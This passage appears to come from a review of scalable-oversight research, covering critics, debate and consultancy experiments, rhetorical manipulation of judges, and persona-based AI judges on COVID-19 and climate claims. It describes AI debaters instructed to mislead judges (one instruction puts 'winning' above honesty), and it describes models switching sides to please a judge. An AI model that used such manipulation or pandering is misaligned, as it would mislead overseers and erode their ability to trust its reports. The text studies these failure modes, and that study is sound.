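This suggests another explanation for the student experiment. Wen and colleagues think their model may have learned to predict the tests people write, but training may only have selected for a kind of wrong program that the model already wrote sometimes. A student with ten minutes faces the same difficulty either way, but the two explanations differ on whether more training would make it worse. Zhang's tasks were easier and the models smaller, so the question remains open for larger models.

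### A counterexample from a critic

A reviewer who relies on simple tests needs someone to suggest a harder one. In an invented problem, a program is given a whole number n of up to 18 digits and must print the largest whole number whose square is at most n. One program takes the square root in floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle decimals, and drops the fraction. The reviewer tries 10, 16 and 99, gets the correct answers 3, 4 and 9, and approves the program.

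But floating-point numbers keep only about 16 significant digits. If n is 9,999,999,999,999,999, the program rounds it up to 10,000,000,000,000,000 before taking the root, and prints 100,000,000 instead of the correct 99,999,999.

Suppose a critic points to this input. The reviewer can run the program to confirm that it prints 100,000,000, then square that number and see that the result is one more than n. Coming up with this counterexample requires some knowledge of how computers store numbers, but the reviewer can check it in a minute. Checking also exposes false criticism. If the critic had claimed that the program fails on 99, running it once would have disproved the claim.

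Suppose there are 100 such programs, 60 right and 40 wrong, and that 30 of the wrong ones pass every simple test. A reviewer with only simple tests accepts those 30 of the 40 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 75%. If a critic finds real counterexamples to 20 of them and the reviewer checks each one, the rate falls to 25%. Suppose the critic also raises false objections to six of the right programs. A reviewer who checks the objections still accepts all six, while one who believes every objection rejects them. If the reviewer ignores the critic, the false positive rate stays at 75%.

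### When a critic helped AI judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this kind of help with AI models in every role. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model also acted as the critic, with no assigned side, and said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone.

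The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. A computer can check the answers to both, but the judges could not run the programs.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for wrong solutions and one for right solutions. The F1 for wrong solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's rejections that were correct and the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. The F1 for right solutions is calculated the same way from the judge's approvals. A judge that approves every solution from a system that is right 90% of the time scores a macro-F1 of only 47%.

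The table compares consultancy with the full exchange between proposer and critic. The paper reports wrong approvals as a share of all verdicts. Dividing that share by the share of solutions that were wrong gives the approximate false positive rates shown here. The last column covers only correct verdicts.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | False positive rate | Verdicts where the judge did its own checking |
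|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

Three of the five pairings improved substantially, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The changes in the other two were not statistically significant, though the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points.

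Elasky and colleagues name two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better at checking solutions than at writing them, and it must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. All five pairings met the first condition, so that isn't enough on its own. The three successful pairings also met the second, but in the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was ahead by only 0.7 points.

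The judge must also check what the critic says. To measure this, Claude Opus read samples of the judges' reasoning and recorded whether the judges had done their own work, such as tracing the code on an example. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked less when there was a critic. The drop was larger when they saw only the critic's opening statement, from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss and from 61% to 25% for the smaller Qwen judge.

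Two transcripts show the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree, a branching network of nodes, with a given total for the sizes of its branches. The program accepted some totals that were too small for any tree. A judge without a critic retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. When the critic gave the true minimum, the judge worked through a three-node case that neither side had tried and found the error. In the other, the critic correctly warned the gpt-oss judge that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the code had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

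The evidence for the checking condition is weaker than these stories suggest. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The critic's advantage could explain all five results by itself. In the successful pairings, judges who heard the full exchange were wrong about 12%, 8% and 19% of the solutions, and the critics were wrong about 11%, 9% and 22%. A judge who had copied the critic every time would have done about as well. Checking matters more when a critic is unreliable or deliberately misleading. These critics had no incentive to mislead, although on code they objected to a correct solution in 3 to 11% of cases, often because they had traced the program incorrectly. The checking rates also come from one AI reviewer's labels, which no person has verified yet.

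The gain depends heavily on the judge. With simpler instructions, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0, because the judge did better without a critic. With the original instructions and a judge as large as the critic, the gain was 3.3 points. Scores with a critic stayed between 83% and 85%.

### Why one critique was nearly enough

The full exchange gave both sides two rounds of speeches. Elasky and colleagues also tried a short version in which the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the two versions led to the same verdict on 94 to 99% of tasks, with no significant difference in macro-F1. In the larger Qwen pairing, the short version used about half as much text.

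The invented example suggests why. Once the reviewer has the sixteen-digit input, running the program on it would settle the dispute, so the proposer's defence adds nothing. The researchers also added more text from the proposer's side by giving the two Qwen pairings a second, independent consultant. This made no significant difference with the larger judge and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points with the smaller one. Longer exchanges might still be useful on tasks where, unlike these, no single check is decisive.

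In an earlier experiment by the same group, using a set of Python tasks called BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong when they heard a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame the answer key. Their audit found faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, including tests that rejected programs for following the instructions. A judge who rightly accepted such a program was counted as accepting a wrong one. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the favourable results come from benchmarks the group chose partly for their cleaner answer keys.

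### Different overseers

The two studies used different overseers, so the critics' success with AI judges does not show that critics would have helped the people in the earlier experiment. Wen and colleagues tested people who had limited time to judge outputs from models trained to win approval. Elasky and colleagues tested AI judges and did not train the proposers to win them over. They also did not include a critic in training, so they do not know whether a model would learn to get past both critic and judge.

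People may well benefit from a critic. The students, unlike the AI judges, could run programs, so they could confirm a counterexample in seconds. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in code, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. On the story questions, a critic that had read the whole text could point to the sentence that contradicts an argument, and three minutes is long enough to look it up. But evaluators might treat the critic as one more opinion, as the gpt-oss judge did. To test this directly, researchers could give students the same misleading programs, each with a critic's counterexample, and count how many they still accept.

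## Debaters who argue for the wrong answer

Unlike the critics that helped AI judges check programs, a debater may have an incentive to mislead the judge. In most debate experiments, one of the two debaters has to defend an answer that the experimenters know is wrong, and that debater wins if the judge believes it. The judge's accuracy then depends on how much harder it is to argue for the wrong answer than for the right one.

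### The assumption behind debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game that one side wins and the other loses. The judge is supposed to pick the debater that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can follow the argument about it.

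The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training both debaters to win should teach them to be honest, because every lie gives the opponent an easy way to win. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They worried, among other things, that a debater might open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that no reply would change the judge's mind.

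"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small test without people. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The lies that still worked mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. They probably worked because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

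Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked whether human biases would break the assumption. They suggested that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. A biased judge who adjusts once someone points out the bias may end up less biased, but one who gladly accepts misleading evidence and rejects arguments against it may end up worse than before. A debater's best strategy would then be to exploit that. They guessed that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, but did not know whether people are above it.

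They also warned that in an experiment with unpractised debaters, the honest side might win only because nobody had learned to lie well. Their own informal trial had a different problem. In a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. They let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

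### Hard reading questions, 2022–2024

The first larger experiments used the short-story questions from QuALITY. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) showed people one human-written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and found no benefit. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about as well without any arguments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) hid the story from the judges and let the debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, show short verified quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts,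 judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. When it was the consultant, they were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges were right 88% of the time with AI debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Khan and colleagues note that this depends on verified quotations, without which a debater could invent a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues) found that when debaters had no hidden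 text to draw on, debate beat assigned consultancy but was not clearly better than letting the AI judge answer alone. The gains with hidden texts also came from judges who started without an opinion. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. Later experiments, such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges for their prior beliefs.

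### Four detective stories

A debater can also mislead a judge who has no prior opinion, by exploiting common weaknesses in human reasoning. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four short detective stories whose culprits are known. For each story, they picked the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused this innocent suspect. Each debater recounted the case, made an argument and gave a rebuttal in three separate speeches. The debaters could select and interpret facts from the story but could not invent any. The judges read the debate but not the story.

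In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief wears shoes with pointed heels, which leave dents in thick carpet. A clumsy colonel at the party wears a baggy suit with unusually large pockets. The debater accusing the colonel can emphasize his pockets without saying anything false.

The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques. The first, anchoring, treated one early fact as the standard against which the judge should weigh everything else. The second used fallacies from a list of seven, including the false dilemma, which presents two options as the only ones, and the straw man, which attacks a distorted version of the opponent's claim. The third described ordinary evidence in legal or forensic jargon, so that a witness's mistake about the time might become "a localized temporal inconsistency". The fourth lengthened the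 case by adding another reason.

They applied each of the four techniques to the true side and to the false side, in two versions each. With one plain debate per story, that made 17 debates for each of the four stories, or 68 in total. They recruited 400 people online, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The researchers excluded 31, nearly all for reading implausibly fast. Of the 369 who remained, 297 judged a manipulated debate and 72 a plain one.

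### Separating persuasion from truth

It matters that both sides get the techniques, because accuracy alone doesn't measure how persuasive the techniques are. Suppose judges pick the true side in 60% of plain debates, and jargon moves ten verdicts in every hundred towards whichever side uses it. If only the false side used jargon, accuracy would fall to 50%, and researchers might conclude that jargon helps liars. If only the true side used it, accuracy would rise to 70%, and they might recommend jargon. If each side used it in half the debates, accuracy would stay at 60%, but verdicts would still move towards the side using jargon, which is the effect Liu and colleagues measured.

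They called the side that spoke first A and the other side B. In their regression, p is the probability that a judge chooses A, and X is +1 if A was manipulated, −1 if B was, and 0 if neither was:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

Here α measures the general tendency to choose A, and β measures the tendency to choose the manipulated side. X is 1 when A is manipulated and −1 when B is. The fitted values were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. With A manipulated, the log-odds are 0.814, which is a 69.3% chance of choosing A. With B manipulated, they are 0.082, or 52.0%. Switching the manipulation from one side to the other changes X by two, so the effect of a single manipulation is half the gap between these probabilities, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). In the raw verdicts, people chose A 66.9% of the time when A was manipulated and 49.7% when B was, which gives the same effect.

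The plain debates fit this pattern less well. People chose A 70.8% of the time when neither side was manipulated, slightly more often than they did when A was manipulated. Taken at face value, the techniques helped B by 21 points and did nothing for A. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the 70.8% figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and chance may explain much of the difference between the two sides. But 8.6 points is an average over both sides, and the data don't show that each side would gain that much.

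No single technique had a statistically significant effect:

| Technique | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The intervals are wide because only about 75 people judged debates with any given technique. The four estimates are close together, and a test found no difference between them (p = 0.956). The table doesn't show that length is the most dangerous technique. The longer arguments contained a second relevant reason, supported by facts from the story, so judges who moved towards that side may have been responding to evidence, as they should.

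### Speaking order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that people favour the first speaker.

The speaking order never changed within a story, so its effect cannot be separated from differences between the stories. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. If the second pair was harder, the same gap would appear without any order effect.

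There is some evidence against this. Six AI judges also read the four plain debates and got 5 of 12 verdicts right in the first pair and 8 of 12 in the second. So the second pair was not harder for every kind of judge, but AI judges may have their own order preferences. Running the same debates with the speakers swapped would settle the question. The 8.6-point shift doesn't have this problem, because every story had manipulated debates on both sides.

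### Noticing the manipulation

After giving their verdicts, people answered questions about bias in the debate, which the questionnaire defined as features of style or reasoning that might sway a judge. In manipulated debates, 55% said they had noticed some, compared with 49% in plain debates. Only 88 of the 297 people who judged manipulated debates (30%) correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified the technique.

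Those 88 people chose the manipulated side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This may mean that people who notice a manipulation resist it. But the question came after the verdict, so some people may have rejected a side first and called it biased later. Noticing the manipulation made little difference to accuracy. Those who named the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The manipulated side was right half the time, so distrusting its argument didn't help much.

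People's confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Fewer than half of those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were correct. In the hidden-text debates run by Khan and colleagues, by contrast, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Part of the difference may be that judges in those debates could trust the quotations they saw, so a confident judge often had a decisive sentence from the story.

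The written explanations show the same pattern. People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Much of this gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of those 16 reasoned that the colonel's pockets gave him the better opportunity. Physical evidence rarely came up in the two stories that people found hardest, so telling judges to look for it might not have helped them there.

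### How much this counts against debate

Judges picked the true side about 51% of the time in both plain and manipulated debates. The techniques changed which side won without changing overall accuracy, as one would expect when they help the true side as often as the false one. Being right raised a debater's chance of winning only a point or two above 50%, while using one of the techniques raised it by 8.6 points. A debater trained on these verdicts would therefore have more reason to improve its rhetoric than its facts.

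That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since the researchers picked the innocent suspects who looked most guilty. They also had no comparison groups that read the full story or only one side's case. The experiment therefore can't show whether the debates helped people, made no difference or misled them.

The experiment also left out rebuttals of the rhetoric, which should protect the judge in a debate. To keep the comparison clean, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches. The opponent still argued against the accusation, but it never pointed out a false dilemma or explained that a technical phrase added nothing. The experiment therefore didn't test whether rhetoric is easy to refute, as Irving and colleagues had claimed lies are. It shows that people don't filter out such techniques by themselves. A follow-up could let the opponent respond to them and measure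 how much of the 8.6 points remains.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case so complicated that the opponent can't efficiently find the false step. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge a specific error.

The way the researchers selected their debates pushes the estimate up. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one of the six AI judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. In a story about a stolen school trophy, for example, five of the six judges accused the culprit after the plain debate, but none did after a version in which the false side used jargon. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and unselected rhetoric would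 probably sway judges less.

However, training is also a form of selection, with far more attempts and a reward for each success. The debaters in this experiment followed instructions to use one technique at a time, and nobody trained them to win. Trained debaters might find more effective manipulations or combine several, but they might also get better at exposing an opponent's tricks.

The available evidence on training is more favourable to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. This held even when each side gave only one speech and neither debater could answer the other. The researchers compared these debaters with pairs of models trained as consultants. The judge saw two opposing speeches in both cases, but was more accurate with the debaters. Training against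 an opponent seems to change what a model learns to say. But those judges were AI models answering reading questions, and they may not share the weaknesses that the detective debates exploited in people.

### What counts as lying

In Irving and colleagues' proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may even agree, so neither is forced to lie. Most experimenters instead assign one debater the wrong answer and treat that debater as the liar. The reasoning is that if an honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty must be the best strategy.

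Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, object that lying also requires believing that the claim is false. A debater who believes the wrong answer could argue for it just as well as its opponent argues for the right one. To study the effect of belief alone, they used questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put 300 such questions to four models and kept the 145 on which each model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge.

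All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, both in debate and in consultancy. The difference doesn't seem to come from worse writing. When another model compared single arguments without knowing what the writer believed, it rated those that went against the writer's belief as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions may explain some of the advantage. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge gave the same verdict on a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a great deal, but they didn't measure them. Companies train their models in similar ways, so the judge and the debaters may share many moral views. A debater who argued for its own belief would then often be telling the judge what it already believed. Testing questions on which the debater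 and the judge disagree would separate the two explanations.

In some of the debates, the models could also pick their own side, as in the original proposal. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, the model often switched to the side that would suit the judge, but it rarely switched without the description. So even when no debater is assigned the wrong answer, a model may still argue for an answer it doesn't believe.

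If debaters are more persuasive when they believe their answer, experiments with assigned sides may be measuring the effect of belief along with the effect of evidence. A debater who has read the hidden story usually knows which answer is right, so the one assigned that answer tends to have both better evidence and more sincere belief. On a question that the model gets wrong, belief would instead help the debater arguing for the wrong answer. This would matter most for misconceptions that a model has picked up from people, because the judge may well share them. Experimenters could check for this effect by asking each debater for its own answer before the debate, then reporting the judges' accuracy separately for questions that the debaters got wrong.

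## Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19 and climate

The judge's beliefs matter, as do the debaters'. Most judges of the short-story debates had started without an opinion, so Salman Rahman, Saadia Gabriel and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and elsewhere looked for people who already held strong opinions. They presented their results in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

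### The judges and the claims

The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States about their background, their politics and their views on the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks. They shortlisted 158 people whose answers were clear and consistent, then dropped those who had rushed or written too little. That left 68 judges, of whom 34 held mainstream scientific views and 34 were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

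The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts label claims as true or false by comparing them with scientific journal articles. GPT-4o screened the claims against six criteria. For example, a non-expert had to find both answers believable, and a person's views on COVID-19 had to be able to influence the answer. The researchers then checked the selection by hand and kept 121 claims, including that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus and that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o also matched claims to the survey questions, so that judges assessed claims on subjects they had already given opinions about.

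### Three rounds with one adviser or two

Judges began each session by marking a claim true or false and rating their confidence from 0 to 100. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either copy after each round. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned answer, and the judge questioned it in the same way. The consultant's instructions included the reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Judges then gave a final answer, a new confidence rating and a written explanation. A session took about 11 minutes.

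The advisers could cite web pages that Rahman and colleagues had collected for each side, including misinformation for the false side. Judges could not consult the sources themselves. The researchers found plenty of accurate pages but often had to search unreliable sites for misinformation, so the truthful side probably had better material. This imbalance may be realistic for COVID-19, but it would not exist for every subject on which people are misled.

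In one debate, the claim was that most coronaviruses are seasonal and peak in winter. The first debater pointed to common human strains that follow this pattern. The second replied that the viruses behind COVID-19 and MERS do not, and that many animal strains have no clear season. The judge had to decide which viruses the claim covered as well as which evidence to believe. Presenting conflicting evidence was the advisers' most common strategy. Two AI models that labelled the transcripts both detected it in 67% of debates, while emotional appeals were rare. The experiment is therefore more informative about conflicting evidence than about the sort of rhetoric that Liu and colleagues tested.

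### Two different gains

Each protocol produced 448 usable sessions. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The table splits these figures by group. Rahman and colleagues report the harmful reversals for mainstream judges. The other reversals and the corrections are calculated from the number of judges who changed their answer and the net change in accuracy.

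| Judges and protocol | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Corrections | Harmful reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 19.9% | 14.9% |

The paper's best-known figure is a 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges, which is the difference between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points. Most of the remaining difference arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points.

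The corresponding gap for sceptics was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The abstract gives this figure as the amount by which debate helps sceptical judges "move toward accurate views", but they gained 7.0 points from debate. Debate therefore helped the two groups equally. The gap was smaller for sceptics because they also improved by 5 points under consultancy.

The two groups may not really have responded differently to consultancy. Rahman and colleagues tested whether the effect of the protocol depended on the judge's beliefs, using a regression that allowed for repeated answers by the same person. The result was not significant (p = 0.13).

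### Where debate's advantage came from

Debate's advantage over consultancy came entirely from fewer harmful reversals, which fell among mainstream judges from 22.9% under consultancy to 8.6% under debate. Corrections of mistakes were almost equally common under the two methods among mainstream judges, at 15.5% and 15.4% of sessions, and slightly less common under debate among sceptics.

Consultancy does so much damage because some judges who start out right hear only the case for the wrong answer. In the 140 sessions where this happened, judges kept the right answer 49.3% of the time (39.5% for mainstream judges and 60.9% for sceptics). Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement with the consultant often triggered resistance, but their figures suggest that judges switched sides in about 60% of all sessions where a consultant contradicted them, rightly or wrongly.

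Judges were not completely credulous, since they switched in 74.7% of the sessions where a right consultant contradicted a wrong judge, compared with 50.7% where a wrong consultant contradicted a right one. But across all the sessions with a wrong consultant, including those where the judge already agreed with it, they accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. This false positive rate was 71% for mainstream judges and 53% for sceptics. Sceptics gave in to a right consultant almost as often as mainstream judges did (72.1% against 77.5%), which suggests that the difference in false positives wasn't simply due to sceptics trusting the AI less.

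A truthful consultant also changed mistaken judges' minds more often than a debate did, about 75% of the time compared with about 45%. This makes sense because in a debate the mistaken judge also hears someone defend the mistake. But a judge can't tell a truthful consultant from an untruthful one, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' objection to assigned consultancy as a baseline applies here too.

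Debate also improved judges' sense of when they were right. Their Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate, but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges were slightly worse than that before the sessions and better than it only after debate. However, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session still grew more confident, by 9.9% on average after a debate and 20.0% after consultancy.

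Selection and practice both complicate the comparison between protocols. All 68 judges took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Before the debates, these 51 were only about 2 points more accurate than the full group had been before consultancy, but people who read arguments closely may be harder to mislead. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice. The gain in accuracy within debate sessions, from 63.2% to 70.1%, doesn't depend on this comparison. But the study had no control group that spent 11 minutes thinking again or searching the web, so it is hard to say how much of that gain required a debate.

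### How misled were the sceptics?

Before hearing any arguments, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so knowing a judge's group would have barely helped predict whether they would get a claim wrong. Across the debate and consultancy sessions combined, accuracy was 60.6% for sceptics and 63.8% for mainstream judges. The 3.2-point difference is about as large as its standard error, even before adjusting for each judge having answered several questions.

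If a sceptic's beliefs lowered accuracy by 30 points on the claims they affected and made no difference elsewhere, they would need to affect only about one claim in nine to produce the whole difference. The sceptics' overall results show nothing like the earlier worked example of five judges, in which a misconception pushed accuracy on the affected questions down to 20%.

The effect may have been weak because the screening ensured only that beliefs could influence the answers, not that the sceptics' beliefs would lead to wrong ones. Believing that the virus was man-made has no bearing on whether men have more antibodies than women. A sceptic who thinks all masks are useless may still correctly accept that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical ones. Rahman and colleagues use the same claim to make the opposite point, that someone who correctly believes in masks may still struggle with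 the details. Recruitment may have weakened the effect further, since people who give clear and consistent answers to a long survey are probably better informed than the average sceptic.

Misconceptions could still have mattered on particular claims. If sceptics did badly on vaccine claims but well on claims where mainstream judges were too trusting, the averages would not show either effect. One could test this by picking the claims on which the two groups' first answers differed most and measuring how debate changed those answers.

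Both groups of judges began with similar error rates and improved by the same amount. The simplest explanation is that debate supplied useful evidence to judges who mostly made mistakes because they didn't know the answer. For example, a judge might not know whether men have more antibodies, without holding a false belief about it. The experiment does show that people with sceptical views about COVID-19 can still benefit from a debate, but the available evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that debate corrects biased judges' false beliefs.

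The judges' confidence is a rough sign of stronger beliefs, because a person with a misconception should usually be confident in the wrong answer. The table shows the share of initially wrong answers that each protocol corrected.

| Confidence before the session | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% |

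Debate corrected only a third of the mistakes that judges had been most confident about, fewer than consultancy did. None of the differences between protocols was statistically significant. Debate still did better overall among confident judges, because it misled fewer of those who had been right (13.1% against 26.7%). Confident mistakes may be the closest thing in this experiment to misconceptions, and debate had the most difficulty with them. Carro and colleagues later chose false beliefs that influenced people's answers more strongly, and gave each person only one debate.

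### Climate claims

In an early version of the paper, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues added human judges for the published version and found that debate again beat consultancy. They put the advantage at 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The overall gap on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the gap on climate was presumably close to 4. The largest gap they report, 15.2 points for mainstream judges, also comes from COVID-19.

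Testing climate as well as COVID-19 makes it less likely that the advantage is specific to COVID-19. But as before, one can infer little about misconceptions from a smaller gap between protocols without knowing how often climate sceptics were wrong at the start and how many of those mistakes debate corrected.

The researchers tested the AI judges on 184 climate claims from a dataset called Climate-FEVER and counted 146 of them as true. A judge who called every claim true would be right about 79% of the time, which is the baseline for judging accuracy on these claims. On both COVID-19 and climate, AI judges did well with a truthful consultant and badly with a wrong one, while debate gave steadier results. One of the two AI judges, GPT-4o, was also affected by whether the truthful debater spoke first.

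### Can an AI judge stand in for a sceptic?

Hiring people is slow and expensive, so Rahman and colleagues also tried to imitate their judges with GPT-4o. They gave each AI judge a persona based on a real participant, with details such as age, education, religion and politics, and yes-or-no answers to questions about COVID-19, for example whether the virus was man-made and whether vaccines are safe and effective. Debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt their arguments to it in the public version, but they were not shown it in the private version.

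| Judge | Accuracy after debate on COVID-19 claims |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a private persona | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a public persona | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges with human-like personas might help supervise advanced models. If the only aim is an accurate judge, 78.5% is better than 70.1%. But the result is puzzling as a simulation of misled people. About half of the real participants were sceptics, so many of the personas contained false beliefs, yet adding personas made GPT-4o 7 to 9 points more accurate. A model that had adopted those beliefs should have become less accurate, or at best stayed the same.

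The persona may have changed something other than the judge's beliefs. In the consultancy experiment, the instructions for judges with personas also contained extra rules about evidence, such as treating it as verified only if it came with a source. These rules could make a judge more careful regardless of what it had been told about vaccines. Isolating the persona's effect would require keeping every other instruction the same.

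The researchers also checked how often AI judges gave the same verdict as people on the same claims. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. For sceptical people, agreement fell from 70.4% to 64.8%. Some agreement is inevitable when both judges are usually right. If a person is right 70.1% of the time, an AI judge with a public persona is right 78.5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong with probability

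0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 = 0.615

For the AI judge without a persona, the same calculation gives 0.580. The observed agreement was about 10 points above this level without a persona but only about 5 points above it with one. The personas seem to have made GPT-4o's mistakes after debates less like people's. In consultancy, they brought it closer to people, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

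Carro and colleagues had the opposite problem with Claude Sonnet 4, which was far less accurate when instructed to hold a false belief than the sceptics were in the COVID-19 experiment. An instructed belief can apparently leave an AI judge's accuracy almost unchanged or almost destroy it, depending on the wording and the claims. In their earlier study of debaters' beliefs, Carro and colleagues had warned that an AI judge probably reproduces human judgment poorly where prior beliefs matter.

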